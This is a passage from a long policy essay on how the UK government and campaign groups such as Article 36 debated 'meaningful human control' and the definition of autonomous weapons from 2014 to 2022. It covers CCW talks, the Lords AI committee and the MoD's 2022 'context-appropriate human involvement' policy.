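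The directive's purpose helps to explain the wording. *Human Machine Interaction in the Development Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the expert group, describes how the Department of Defense issued the directive after a working group reviewed past uses of autonomy in weapons. One aim was to make "unintended engagements", uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to target, less likely and less harmful. The weapon is meant to do what people intended, and they can form that intention long before it fires.

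This argument has some merit. A sailor who fires a homing missile at a warship may be unable to steer it or call it back, but has still made a judgement about that ship. An operator who can stop a weapon at any moment may not know what it is targeting, in which case the control is of little use. Article 36 added "meaningful" because it had the same concern.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC thought the two phrases seemed intended to express the same idea but might differ in connotation. They wrote that "control" is more likely to ensure that people have the power to reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. A commander who exercises judgement in the morning may have no power over what happens in the afternoon. As a design rule, the directive also requires only that a weapon allow judgement, which is weaker than requiring somebody to exercise it in each attack.

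Israel also preferred "judgment". It said that appropriate human judgement was already built into the design, testing and deployment of weapons, so a requirement of meaningful human control was unnecessary, which was the conclusion campaigners feared.

### Too loose or too strict

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who were sympathetic to the standard, raised another objection in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They argued that states, scholars and campaigners had all made the mistake of seeking one formula for every weapon in every use, and that such formulas generally turn out "overly permissive" or "overly restrictive". They gave the Dutch "wider loop" as an example of the permissive kind, because it locates control at the planning stage.

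According to UNIDIR, the American analyst Paul Scharre examined a set of minimum standards for meaningful control proposed at the May 2014 meeting and found that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail them. An official responsible for those weapons would have had good reason to be cautious about the phrase.

The objection applies to a formula that specifies a fixed procedure, such as a human pressing a button for each shot. It has less force against one that specifies a result, such as a human having enough knowledge and power to make a legal judgement about each attack, because the means of achieving it can vary. By 2020, Article 36 also accepted that context matters. Its paper *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response?* (Moyes, 2020) approved of the UK's view that different settings may require different constraints for human control to be sufficient. The two sides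 still disagreed about whether that control had to apply to each attack.

The campaign group Article 36 (2015) told the November meeting that it was surprised to hear states call meaningful human control vague or narrow while promising that their weapons would always be under human control. It said these states should be able to explain how they ensured that control. Reaching Critical Will reports the group as arguing that, once several states had done so, their explanations would help to define the limits of acceptable autonomy.

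This is a good reply to a government that has promised human control, as the UK had, because removing the word "meaningful" doesn't make the promise clearer. UNIDIR added that IHL already contains undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". A government could still answer that it interprets its own promises, whereas other states and international courts would help to interpret a treaty. It might therefore want more precision in a treaty than in a speech, but that is a reason to define the term, which the campaigners were asking states to do.

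### What British officials said about the phrase

The government did not reject the phrase at first. In November 2014 it told Parliament that meaningful human control was "an emergent concept" that the UK was "working to define with interested parties". In the same answer, which Article 36 quoted in its briefing to MPs, the government said that in British practice a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. It added that humans also found the targets, except with a few defensive systems for use against objects, such as the Phalanx gun, which still needed a human to authorise the release.

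Taken literally, this is close to Article 36's test. But the MoD had argued in 2011 that people could not react to incoming fire in time, so authorising a release from Phalanx presumably meant switching it to automatic, and "release" could cover everything the gun did afterwards.

Article 36 prepared questions about this difficulty for a meeting of MPs, campaigners and the UK's Geneva delegation on 25 March 2015. It asked whether, if a commander selected a group of military vehicles as the objective, the weapon could choose which vehicles to hit after release, determine for itself what target to strike, or have even more freedom. The group also urged the UK to support its standard, which it thought was in line with British policy as long as the UK recognised that human control had to be meaningful.

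The UK delegation did not take up the suggestion in Geneva the next month. UNA-UK (2015) reported that the UK's opening statement asked for international agreement on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons but "failed to endorse" meaningful human control. The UK was therefore asking states to start with the problem of definition, which Amoroso and Tamburrini say the phrase would have let them avoid.

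The next day the UK and France said that they did not intend to acquire fully autonomous weapons. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch (2015) welcomed this, but Human Rights Watch was disappointed that both countries insisted any new law was unnecessary and undesirable. To explain some states' reluctance, Article 36 told delegates that whether states found the concept useful probably depended on whether they wanted to develop fully autonomous weapons. By that reasoning the UK should have found it useful, since it had just said that it did not intend to acquire such weapons. The explanation fits the UK only if British officials meant something unusual by "fully autonomous".

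Kayser and Denk report that in 2016 the UK called the concept of meaningful human control too subjective and ambiguous, and said it preferred "intelligent partnership". The UK was objecting to the phrase itself, whereas most of its arguments in these years were against a ban or a treaty. UNIDIR had also called "meaningful" inherently subjective, because people give different meanings to the same facts. But "intelligent partnership" is no more precise. It omits both "human" and "control", and could describe an arrangement in which the machine chooses the targets.

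The objection did not last. In 2017, according to Kayser and Denk, the UK mentioned meaningful human control as a "key concept" that states needed to define, which was roughly what the government had told Parliament in 2014. Over three years, British officials had called the concept emergent, then too ambiguous, then key. These positions may have been consistent, if officials thought the idea was promising but the wording was unfinished. Either way, the ambiguity of the phrase doesn't seem to have been a settled reason for declining the standard.

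### The British case against new law

The UK was much more consistent in opposing a treaty. In November 2015 it told the CCW that international humanitarian law was "appropriate and sufficient". In 2018, UNA-UK reported, it told campaigners who had written to ask for a ban that existing humanitarian law was sufficient to regulate human control in weapons.

In April 2016, Article 36 wrote in *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* that the UK appeared to be the only state to have explicitly ruled out new international law and had offered no "substantive rationale". Article 36 thought this fitted a pattern, because the UK had taken similar positions early in the international processes on incendiary weapons, landmines and cluster munitions.

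Article 36's main complaint was that the UK had still not explained what human control consisted of. The group also thought the UK's futuristic idea of autonomous weapons left the government free to develop simpler ones. It pointed to Taranis, an experimental stealth drone from the MoD and the arms company BAE Systems, which had been used to test autonomous functions, including finding and engaging targets. The group asked the government to publish a policy on how it kept existing and future weapons under human control, to say what autonomy meant for the concept of an individual attack, and to support negotiations on a ban.

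"No substantive rationale" is a little harsh, because by 2017 Kayser and Denk could quote several British arguments against a pre-emptive ban besides the claim that IHL was enough to assess any future weapon. The UK said that increasingly autonomous technology might have legitimate non-lethal uses, such as in logistics, and that a ban could stifle research into them. It also said that states did not yet understand the technology's opportunities and dangers, so legislating now might produce "generalised and unclear language". It wanted states to comply better with existing law, including the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, before anyone wrote more law.

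The argument about logistics is weak against the campaigners' proposal, since a self-driving supply truck is not a weapon. The Dutch made a stronger version of it when they opposed a moratorium on developing fully autonomous weapons, on the grounds that most artificial intelligence comes from civilian work, such as driverless cars, and that a moratorium was unlikely to be effective. The argument about unclear language is more serious and close to the UK's objection to the phrase. But it concerns when and how to write a rule, and would no longer apply once states had agreed on clear terms.

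### Control over a weapon's whole life

In August 2018 the UK gave the expert group a paper listed by Reaching Critical Will as *Human Machine Touchpoints*. It discussed human control in some detail, and its subtitle describes it as a perspective on human control over "weapon development and targeting cycles". According to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, the UK repeated that existing law was enough to govern weapons from design to disposal, but was willing to discuss how to deliver human control, which UNA-UK welcomed. Other delegations referred to the paper as a starting point.

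The UK was also less obstructive at that meeting than Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which strongly opposed work towards any new measure, even a political declaration. The UK said only that it supported the group's existing mandate and was not prepared to move to a mandate to negotiate.

Treating human control as covering a weapon's whole lifecycle has advantages. If engineers build a weapon that behaves unpredictably, even attentive operators can't control it in battle. Operators also need training, because they can't make good decisions about a system they don't understand. But engineers, testers and instructors do their work months or years before an attack, so they make the weapon more controllable without deciding whether it should hit a particular target. A state that counts all this work as human control can therefore report a lot of it while saying little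 about how people control the attack itself.

Moyes nevertheless approved of much of what the UK had said up to March 2020. The UK accepted that people could exercise control by limiting the types of target, the duration and location of the weapon's operation, and the number of times it could apply force. It also held that both design and training should make a weapon understandable to its operator. Moyes thought these positions agreed with the main points of Article 36's thinking, and that many states could unite around them if the UK gathered its scattered statements into one document.

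The limit on the number of uses of force is particularly relevant to Article 36's test, because a weapon that can strike only once cannot move on to another attack without a person's decision. But the UK described this limit as one way people can exercise control, and did not commit to using it every time.

Moyes criticised the UK for always presenting this material alongside the claim that existing law was sufficient, which made the material hard for other states to build on. He also argued against the claim itself. The UK could say that the law requires a commander to set the area and duration of an autonomous weapon's operation, and that operators must be able to understand the weapon, but other states might read the law differently. If states disagree about what the law requires, it is hard to maintain that the law is already adequate, and a government that holds the stricter reading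 has a reason to want it in writing. The UK could have replied that a treaty might adopt the looser reading, especially in a forum that works by consensus, but this isn't among the reasons it gave.

### The exchange of letters in 2020

By 2020 thirty states were seeking a ban. The chair of that year's talks had asked states for papers on how to put into practice the guiding principles the CCW had adopted in 2019. One of these principles concerned the interaction between humans and machines. Article 36's *Moving towards detail and substance in autonomous weapons discussions* contains a letter in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged the UK to use the opportunity to explain its concept of human control.

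The UK contributed a commentary on the principles and an expert paper, *The human role in autonomous warfare*. It cautioned against reading the expert paper as a formal representation of British policy. The paper gives two reasons for keeping human control over the use of force, "assigning responsibility and preserving dignity". Human Rights Watch and IHRC had given both in 2016, so the UK's experts and the campaigners were close to agreeing on the purpose of control.

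The campaign's British members wrote to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, on 20 November (Article 36, *Letter to the UK government*). They praised the UK for agreeing that human control should be central to the talks and for supplying useful detail. Their main concern was that the UK's view of control might "disproportionally focus" on the early stages of research and development. They accepted that human involvement mattered throughout the lifecycle, but wanted more attention to how people would keep control over "actual, specific battlefield decisions". They thought this required positive obligations to limit where and for how long a weapon operates and to specify its targets.

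Moyes had found the same kinds of limit in the UK's own statements. The remaining disagreement was therefore about whether the limits should be obligations, and whether they had to be tight enough for someone to make a decision about each attack.

In the letter, the campaigners also asked what evidence the UK had for its claim that automating some targeting tasks could have humanitarian benefits. They cited an interview in which General Sir Nick Carter, the head of the armed forces, had imagined an army of 120,000 in which 30,000 "might be robots", and asked whether the policy had changed.

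It had not, according to the reply of 4 January 2021 from the government's arms control unit, which the MoD and the Foreign Office run jointly. Ministry of Defence (2021) repeated that British weapons would always be under human control, and added that none would be capable of attacking targets without it. The reply called it "crucial" to examine how people and machines interact across the lifecycle, "from development right through to end use", and suggested that states share good practice for each stage. It did not address the point about specific battlefield decisions.

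On new law, the reply said that technology could help forces comply with IHL and so protect civilians and others who are not fighting. It said a binding treaty "which hampers the legitimate development and use of such technologies would be counterproductive". Read strictly, the objection applies only to a treaty that hampers legitimate technology, and leaves open whether the campaigners' treaty would do so.

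UNA-UK took it as an objection to any ban, and answered that a ban need not stop technology that protects civilians. It asked the government to publish any research it had on how a treaty would affect such technology. It also reminded the government that states had negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside the CCW. The UK disagreed with that move at first but later joined both negotiations and signed both treaties.

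## 2017 to 2018: the dispute over the UK definition of an autonomous weapon

British officials used "fully autonomous" in an unusual sense. When the UK told the CCW that it did not intend to acquire fully autonomous weapons, MoD doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's broader intentions, and no such machine existed. In 2018 a House of Lords committee asked the government to bring its definition closer to other countries', and the government refused.

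### A definition written for drones

The wording predates the campaign against killer robots and appears in the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010), a note on terminology. The ministry wrote the note because people were using "automated" and "autonomous" interchangeably, even about the same aircraft. Under its definitions, an automated system responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It can choose between courses of action to bring about a desired state without depending on human oversight, although a human may still oversee it. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

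The MoD's explanation set an even higher threshold for autonomy. It said that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would need the same understanding of a situation as a human. The MoD expected people to describe increasingly capable aircraft as autonomous. But it said the armed forces should consider an aircraft only automated as long as somebody could show that it logically followed a set of rules and lacked human-level understanding. Drone Wars UK (2011) soon pointed out that many of the scientists and companies developing these systems used the word "autonomous" quite differently.

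The Ministry of Defence (MoD) repeated both definitions in its 2011 note, where it also said a drone could lawfully fire based on its own sensors. In August 2017 it put them into full doctrine in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The MoD no longer mentioned self-awareness when it explained the terms, but it still described fully autonomous weapons as machines that understand higher-level intent. It thought these were unlikely to exist for many years, "if at all". It also acknowledged that countries defined the terms in considerably different ways, and told its staff that the British definitions mattered because they were "tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons".

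### What the promise left open

In the same publication, the MoD said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that could understand higher-level intent, which the MoD believed no machine could do yet and perhaps none ever would. The promise therefore ruled out almost nothing that a British company could have built in 2017. Even a drone that searched a district all day for a type of vehicle to attack would have counted as automated if it followed set rules.

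Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) also argued that such statements "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint" on increasingly autonomous British weapons.

That is true of this promise, but the government had also promised that all its weapons, including automated ones, would always be under human control. In 2017 the MoD explained this second promise much as Alistair Burt had in 2013, by pointing to the person who sets a weapon's parameters, and it still did not say how tight those parameters had to be. It kept one firmer requirement from 2011, that whoever is legally responsible for a long mission in complex surroundings must supervise it throughout. This requirement would have restricted the drone in the example more than the promise about autonomous weapons did.

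The MoD also explained why it did not want fully autonomous weapons. It wrote that commanders and politicians were highly unlikely to want machines that could limit their own decision-making, both in strategy and on the battlefield. This is a plausible reason to avoid a machine that runs a campaign, but it is less relevant to a weapon that picks out one truck on a road, because most commanders would not regard that as a loss of authority.

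### One weapon under five definitions

In 2017 UNIDIR compared the British definition with several others, including the broader ones that the ICRC and the United States use.

A loitering munition that attacks enemy radars is classified differently under the ICRC and British definitions. It detects a radar's signals and dives onto it, without anyone choosing that particular radar. The munition is autonomous under the ICRC's definition because it searches for, selects and attacks the target itself, but it is automated under the British definition because it compares signals with a stored list and follows fixed rules. It cannot take account of why the commander wants the radars destroyed, so it would still attack if the reason no longer applied.

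| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | The radar-hunting munition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICRC | It can select and attack targets without human intervention | Autonomous |
| United States | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Autonomous, unless choosing the type of radar before launch counts as selecting the target |
| Netherlands | It selects and engages targets that match set criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Autonomous only if nobody can call it off |
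| France | It has no human supervision or communication link, and can probably learn | Not autonomous, because it follows a fixed programme |
| United Kingdom | It understands higher-level intent and can decide on a course of action | Not autonomous |

The French definition, like the UK's, was narrow and excluded most weapons in service. But the Dutch definition, and much of the French one, depended on whether a person could still supervise or stop the weapon, which an inspector could check. UNIDIR thought it was unclear how to test whether a weapon "understands" an order.

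The British definitions were also unclear about machine learning. UNIDIR asked whether a "predefined set of rules" included a system that had learned from examples. Software trained on thousands of pictures of tanks fits the definition of an automated system poorly, because it does not follow rules that its designers wrote down and can make mistakes that they did not expect. It also cannot understand a commander's intent, so it does not meet the British definition of an autonomous system. UNIDIR also raised the case of a weapon that must stay within a set area and time but finds its own targets there. The British definitions left the status of such a weapon uncertain, although it was the kind that the MoD and Article 36 most needed to discuss.

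### The Lords committee and the government's refusal

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a report mostly about civilian uses, on 16 April 2018. The committee had collected evidence from more than 200 witnesses over ten months, according to Army Technology. It recommended that the UK's definition of autonomous weapons be "the same, or similar, as that used by the rest of the world", and warned that without an agreed definition the country could find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

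In *Lords AI committee*, Article 36 welcomed the recommendation as potentially a significant step and noted that the committee had given the government eight months to make the change. According to UNA-UK's *UK must adopt cooperative approach to stop development of killer robots*, the committee recommended the change because it thought that the definition was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments, that it prevented the UK from acting as a moral and ethical leader, and that it "fundamentally hamstrings" efforts to agree on an international definition.

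The committee was right that the British definition was unusual, but other countries did not agree on a definition for the UK to copy. The government would have had to choose one, and its choice would have affected which British weapons counted as autonomous.

Mark Lancaster, a defence minister, said in November 2017 that the task was "absolutely to get an internationally agreed definition", and that the CCW was the right forum for it. According to Article 36, which cites a written answer from April 2018, MPs also pressed him several times to amend the British definition, and the government rejected their calls. The government replied formally to the Lords committee on 28 June, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In the passage UNA-UK quotes, it said the MoD had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous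 system".

UNA-UK thought this appeared to contradict Lancaster's statement, but a government can keep its own definition while it negotiates a common one. Lancaster's preference for the CCW is also a reason for the UK not to change its definition alone, since an agreement might have required another change. Still, it is a weak reason to keep a definition that the MoD knew other countries did not share, because a government that wanted agreement could have started by moving towards them.

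A further reason can be inferred, although the government did not give it. Under the ICRC's definition, the UK could not have said that it had no autonomous weapons, because it had the Phalanx gun. UNIDIR suggested that some states were reluctant to discuss broad definitions because these might cover existing weapons and call their legitimacy into question. It did not name the UK, but the explanation fits. UNIDIR's answer was to define the whole category first and then decide which weapons in it needed regulating. The United States already had a broad definition in its directive and kept weapons that met it. The UK could have done the same, but it would have had to explain which autonomous weapons it considered acceptable instead of simply promising not to build any.

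### The concept note of May 2018

On 18 May 2018, between the committee's report and the government's reply, the Ministry of Defence published *Human-machine teaming*, a paper about how people and machines might fight together. An annex treated the disputed word less strictly. It said there was no clear or universally agreed boundary between automation and autonomy, because people's use of the term was "subjective and contextual".

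The MoD explained that military technologists often call a system autonomous if it can run for a long time, respond well to its surroundings and operate with little oversight. Even a landmine can sometimes meet this definition. In legal and ethical debates, people often mean something that has agency and makes independent decisions, which arguably only a sentient being could do. The MoD used this second meaning when it restated that it did not operate or plan to develop lethal autonomous weapons, while accepting that Phalanx was "very highly automated". But it thought it was often more useful to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Designers and commanders could give a machine more freedom in some functions than in others, depending on the risks and the gains in efficiency.

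The annex did not replace the old definition, which is still in the paper's glossary. But it did show that the MoD understood that its promise and its critics' complaints relied on different meanings of "autonomous". Someone who uses the technologists' meaning will take the promise as a commitment not to build weapons that run without oversight, a commitment the MoD had not made.

In the paper, the MoD also argued against defining autonomy in law too early. It wrote that Nevada's legislators, wanting to allow driverless cars on public roads, had at first defined autonomous vehicles as those that substituted artificial intelligence for human decisions. This unintentionally restricted sales of ordinary cars, because crash avoidance systems and anti-lock brakes routinely make such substitutions, and the state soon repealed the law. The MoD concluded that governments should look carefully at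 any legal obligation introduced before the technology exists, in case the obligation proves unworkable or others misuse it.

The anti-lock brakes example is a fair warning about the Swiss definition, which included any weapon that partly replaces a human in tasks governed by IHL. UNIDIR thought this definition might cover almost every modern weapon. But the example is a poor argument against the ICRC's definition, which is limited to selecting and attacking targets and so would not count a missile launcher as autonomous because it had anti-lock brakes.

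Campaigners could have used some of the paper's material on human control. The MoD warned that AI might filter information until the operator had only one rational choice, "leading to the illusion of a human made decision". Article 36 had made much the same point when it told MPs that pressing a button on a computer's prompt was not enough. The MoD also described research finding that one person could handle four or five machines at once if none needed concentrated attention, but could "effectively control" 80 or more drones if the swarm appeared as a single entity. The operator of an armed swarm that size might control where it went and when it returned, but could hardly judge 80 separate targets.

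### Article 36's advice

In July, Article 36 called the annex a "subtle but significant" response to pressure from MPs, and thought the Lords committee had probably contributed. The committee's inquiry may have had some influence, but the MoD published the paper only a month after the committee's report, and the government rejected the recommendation six weeks later.

Article 36 no longer wanted a new definition immediately. It said it was "probably prudent" for the UK not to rush, because states disagreed about how to write one. They were beginning to agree, however, that the talks should focus on human control. Article 36 therefore advised the UK to explain what control people must keep when they identify targets and decide to use force against them "in particular places and at particular points in time". It also wanted the government to bring in military and civilian experts and the departments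 working on AI ethics, and to support a CCW mandate to negotiate.

This was good advice. Adopting the ICRC's definition would have made the radar-hunting munition an autonomous weapon, but it would not have settled how a British commander had to control it. A clear rule on control would apply to the munition whatever the MoD called it. The disadvantage of waiting was that ministers could keep offering the old promise as reassurance. UNA-UK was more worried about this, and argued that the high threshold gave "the green light" to an unacceptable degree of autonomy in weapons that the UK did not count as autonomous.

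The UK took up part of the advice in August, when it submitted a paper to the expert group on human control across a weapon's lifecycle. In 2024 the UK declined to adopt any official definition.

### The case for the old definition

The Ministry of Defence (MoD) wrote the definition in 2010, three years before campaigners, who sometimes made it sound like an evasion, launched their international campaign. It had a practical purpose. The MoD already had procedures for clearing automated systems legally, but expected difficulties with autonomous ones because nobody could easily or reliably predict their actions. A lawyer reviewing a weapon needs to know whether it follows fixed rules, and the ICRC's definition does not distinguish weapons that do from weapons that don't.

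UNIDIR also found strengths in the British approach. It thought the MoD was looking ahead to how people and intelligent machines might understand each other's goals. Under the British definition, a machine that made its own decisions counted as autonomous even when a person was watching it, whereas the French definition excluded any supervised weapon.

Lancaster, by then a member of the House of Lords, defended the definition there on 1 November 2021. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* (2021) records that he warned against confusing autonomous weapons with automated ones, and called the definition "quite far-sighted" because it would take account of future developments. The definition, based on machines that can take a general instruction and work out the steps for themselves, has aged better than one based on the drones of 2010 would have. But the MoD could have kept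 it for future weapons and used a broader one for weapons that already chose their own targets.

Lancaster also described automated weapons as those with a human being in the "decision-making cycle". The MoD's definition did not require one. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode counts as automated because it follows its rules, but no human takes part in the decision to fire at a particular missile. Although he was a former defence minister and supported the distinction, Lancaster seems to have thought "automated" implied more human involvement than it did.

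He then asked Baroness Goldie where, between targeting and operating a weapon, a human would intervene. She thanked him for acknowledging "the difficulties that accompany definitions" and answered with the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", but did not say when that involvement would come.

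## 2021 to 2022: the policy of "context-appropriate human involvement"

Lancaster was one of several peers who tried to get a firm commitment from Baroness Goldie on 1 November 2021. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, began by asking what the government thought of recent calls in Geneva for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Goldie said that the UK and its partners were "unconvinced". She explained that states had failed to agree on a definition, so the UK preferred to work out which characteristics of a weapon would allow its users to comply with IHL and which would not.

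### Requests for an unequivocal pledge

Lord West of Spithead had supported automatic ship defences in 2013, but he was alarmed by hand-sized drones with a camera, facial recognition and a small explosive charge. He asked whether the government agreed that a human being should make the decision in any "kill-chain" that ends in a death. Goldie answered that all weapons had to comply with IHL. Lord Coaker, for Labour, asked her to say "unequivocally" that humans would always oversee decisions about lethal force, and she replied that nobody could transfer accountability to a machine. Baroness Smith of Newnham, for the Liberal Democrats, was still unsure whether the minister had ruled out a drone killing someone by itself. Goldie repeated what she had told Lancaster, that British forces do not use lethal systems "without context-appropriate human involvement". The full exchange is on Parallel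 Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

None of the three got a yes or no answer. Coaker asked about oversight, but Goldie answered about responsibility, and a commander can be responsible for a strike that nobody oversaw. Her reply to Smith described what the forces do at present and left open how much human involvement each context requires. Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons* noted that Goldie had not answered Coaker directly. But it summarised her reply to Smith as saying that the UK does not use lethal weapons without human oversight, a pledge she had avoided giving.

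UNA-UK's *Government refuses to rule out development of lethal autonomous weapons* pointed out that the new sentence left the UK free to decide that some contexts required no human in the loop. It also called the sentence less reassuring than the old promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons. This second complaint is debatable, because the MoD defined "autonomous" in a way that meant the old promise excluded very little, whereas Goldie's sentence applied to every lethal system in service. Goldie's sentence is less reassuring, however, than Lord Astor's 2013 promise that weapons would always be under human control.

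Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, made that comparison three weeks later. According to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill Debate* (2021), she told the Lords that the government had assured UNA-UK in February that British weapons would "always be under human control", and that she was concerned that the language seemed to have gone backwards. The House was debating an amendment from Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour Defence Secretary. The amendment would have required the government to review how growing autonomy in weapons might expose British personnel to legal proceedings, and what protection and guidance they needed.

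Browne withdrew the amendment, but it raised a practical difficulty with the new phrase. If officers are to answer for what a weapon does, they need to know beforehand how closely they must control it, and "context-appropriate" does not specify this. The MoD's legal reviews of new weapons might specify it, but Parallel Parliament records Browne's complaint that the MoD kept them secret while the United States and many other countries published theirs. Goldie had already told peers that officials had been working on these issues for 18 months and would publish a strategy soon.

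### The policy of June 2022

On 15 June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) published its Defence AI Strategy and *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which contained the fullest statement of British policy on autonomous weapons up to that time. The MoD did not rule out putting AI in weapons, but said that any weapon able to find, choose and strike targets needed context-appropriate human involvement. People might supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operational parameters. The MoD would decide case by case how much autonomy and what type of control were appropriate, as systematically as it reviews whether new weapons are lawful.

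Annex C, a single page on lethal autonomous weapons, warns that AI might produce weapons that choose and strike targets without context-appropriate human involvement. The MoD called this "not acceptable", and in the same sentence repeated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. "Fully autonomous" therefore seems to have acquired a new meaning. The term no longer required a machine that understands its commander's intentions, and now covered even quite simple weapons if they attacked without appropriate human involvement.

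This made the promise more relevant to weapons that companies could already build. It also made the promise depend on the MoD's own judgement, since a weapon counts as fully autonomous only if the MoD considers the human role inadequate. The MoD added that using such weapons could not satisfy the fundamental principles of IHL. In 2013 Alistair Burt had said both that the law would prevent fully autonomous weapons and that it would regulate their use. The first claim is easier to defend under the new meaning, because the law helps to determine how much human involvement is appropriate.

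A few lines later in Annex C, the MoD opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". It took "meaningful" from Article 36's phrase but replaced "control" with "involvement". "Involvement" is weaker, because somebody can be involved in an attack without determining what the weapon hits.

The MoD did not explain why it chose "involvement" over "control", and it still used "control" in the same document. It said that it could exert "satisfactory and rigorous human control" without constant supervision, and called for "suitable levels of human control" in international rules. Its ethical principles for AI require a clear account of how people exercise control over each system. One possible inference is that "involvement" better suited the approach the UK had developed in its Geneva papers, which counts the work of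 designers, testers and trainers.

The end of the phrase changed too, and this matters more than the change from "control" to "involvement". Article 36 asked for control "over individual attacks", and the MoD offered involvement "throughout their lifecycle". Read strictly, "throughout" includes every use of the weapon, so good engineering could not make up for a careless launch. But it doesn't require anybody to judge each target, and the main text allows the human role during use to consist of limits that somebody has already set.

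### The reasons the MoD gave

The MoD argued, in part, that its uses of AI differ too much for a single rule. It wrote in the policy document's section on implementation that the "vast range of potential use cases" meant that policies could not be "uniform or technology-specific". This is true of everything the document covers, from back-office software to weapons. It is less persuasive about weapons that select and attack targets, a much smaller group that raises the same few legal questions each time. Those weapons also differ from one another, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 had accepted in 2020 that different settings may need different constraints, but a single rule can specify what a commander must know before an attack without specifying how the commander finds it out.

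The MoD also objected to fixing limits early. It compared AI to the electrics in a major system, where planners decide what the system should achieve and engineers make the wiring safe during design, manufacture and use. It thought such limits would risk being "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated". That is a good argument against banning a technique, such as machine learning, because the technique may improve. Article 36's requirements are about what people know and do, so better software would not make them obsolete in the same way. It might make them easier to meet, if it helped operators understand what a weapon would attack.

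The MoD's most specific argument was about speed. It wrote that always requiring real-time supervision might be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance", and gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which might need defences that detect a threat and open fire faster than a human could react. Hypersonic missiles travel at more than five times the speed of sound, which is about 1.7 kilometres a second near the sea's surface. If a ship detects one 25 kilometres away, the crew has around 15 seconds to respond. Somebody might approve a single shot in that time, but could hardly assess several missiles separately.

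This is a sound reason not to require a person to approve every shot, but a weaker reason to reject Article 36's standard, which had never clearly required that. In UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons*, the campaigners accepted that meaningful human control can involve both supervision and limits on the time, area and type of target, including for missile defences like the one in the MoD's example. They thought the important issue was how tight the limits had to be.

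The example also doesn't apply to most other targets. If the target is a lorry driving through a town, an operator has plenty of time to look at a picture of it and decide whether to attack. An armed force might still want a weapon that attacks the lorry unsupervised, for instance because the enemy is jamming the weapon's radio link. It would then have to defend the weapon on other grounds, which the 2022 policy did not attempt to do.

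Some of the policy supports the campaigners' case. The MoD did not believe that a more autonomous weapon was necessarily more capable, and said that forces could gain much greater speed and accuracy without delegating "problematic levels of discretion or judgement" to AI. It made teams of people and machines its default. Under its ethical principles, the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes is "essential", and personnel must have a "context-specific understanding" of the systems they work with. Nobody may deploy a system unless the responsible person is satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. These principles would come close to what Article 36 had asked for in 2013 if they were applied strictly to each individual attack, but the MoD did not say that they applied in this way.

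### "Could mean almost anything"

The British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign responded the same day in a statement that Moyes posted for Article 36. They welcomed the fact that the government had recognised that some uses of machines in combat were unacceptable, had accepted that ethics as well as law should determine which ones, and had dropped what they called its "sci-fi-esque" definition of autonomy.

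Critics mainly objected that the policy did not explain how to assess context-appropriate human involvement, so the phrase "could mean almost anything". They thought the armed forces were in effect telling the public to "leave it to us". The MoD had not mentioned control over how long and where a weapon operates, or the need for people to understand its target profile, including what besides the intended target might trigger it. It also had not said whether a machine could automatically fire on people.

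The phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" excludes a weapon with neither human supervision nor limits on its operation, but every weapon has some limits, if only the range of its fuel, as Article 36 had pointed out in 2013. The MoD mentioned operational parameters but did not say which ones mattered or how narrow they had to be. Without those details, an outsider cannot identify any realistic weapon that the phrase would forbid.

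The complaint about leaving it to the armed forces also has some support in how the MoD made the policy. The MoD had spent over 18 months consulting more than 100 experts about its ethical principles, but its ethics panel, which included Moyes, had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons. UNA-UK had learned through a freedom of information request that the MoD had held no formal public consultation on the ethics of military AI since 2019.

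The campaigners saw one advantage in the vagueness, because little in the policy would prevent the UK from joining a treaty process that other states led. They also changed tactics, recommending in their later summary for parliamentarians that they ask about specific cases instead of making open-ended requests for detail.

They already had a list of cases, which Moyes had drawn up in 2019. Minor (2023), in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted it to a parliamentary inquiry on behalf of Article 36. Some of the questions are whether a weapon may identify people by their biometrics or pick out groups by perceived race, gender or age, and whether the characteristics it looks for may change after activation without anyone certifying the change. Others are about users, who might know what the weapon is supposed to hit but not what its sensors respond to, as can happen when machine learning produces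 the target profile, or might not know what else it could identify as a target.

Article 36 also asked whether the government would accept seven statements about use. According to these, users should be fully responsible for checking the risk to civilians and should understand what kind of force the weapon applies. They should set the number of times it can apply force in one attack, and limit the area and duration of its use so that they can fulfil their legal duties. The weapon should strike soon enough after their legal judgement for that judgement still to be relevant. If a weapon would target certain civilian objects as well as military ones, nobody should use it where the two are mixed together.

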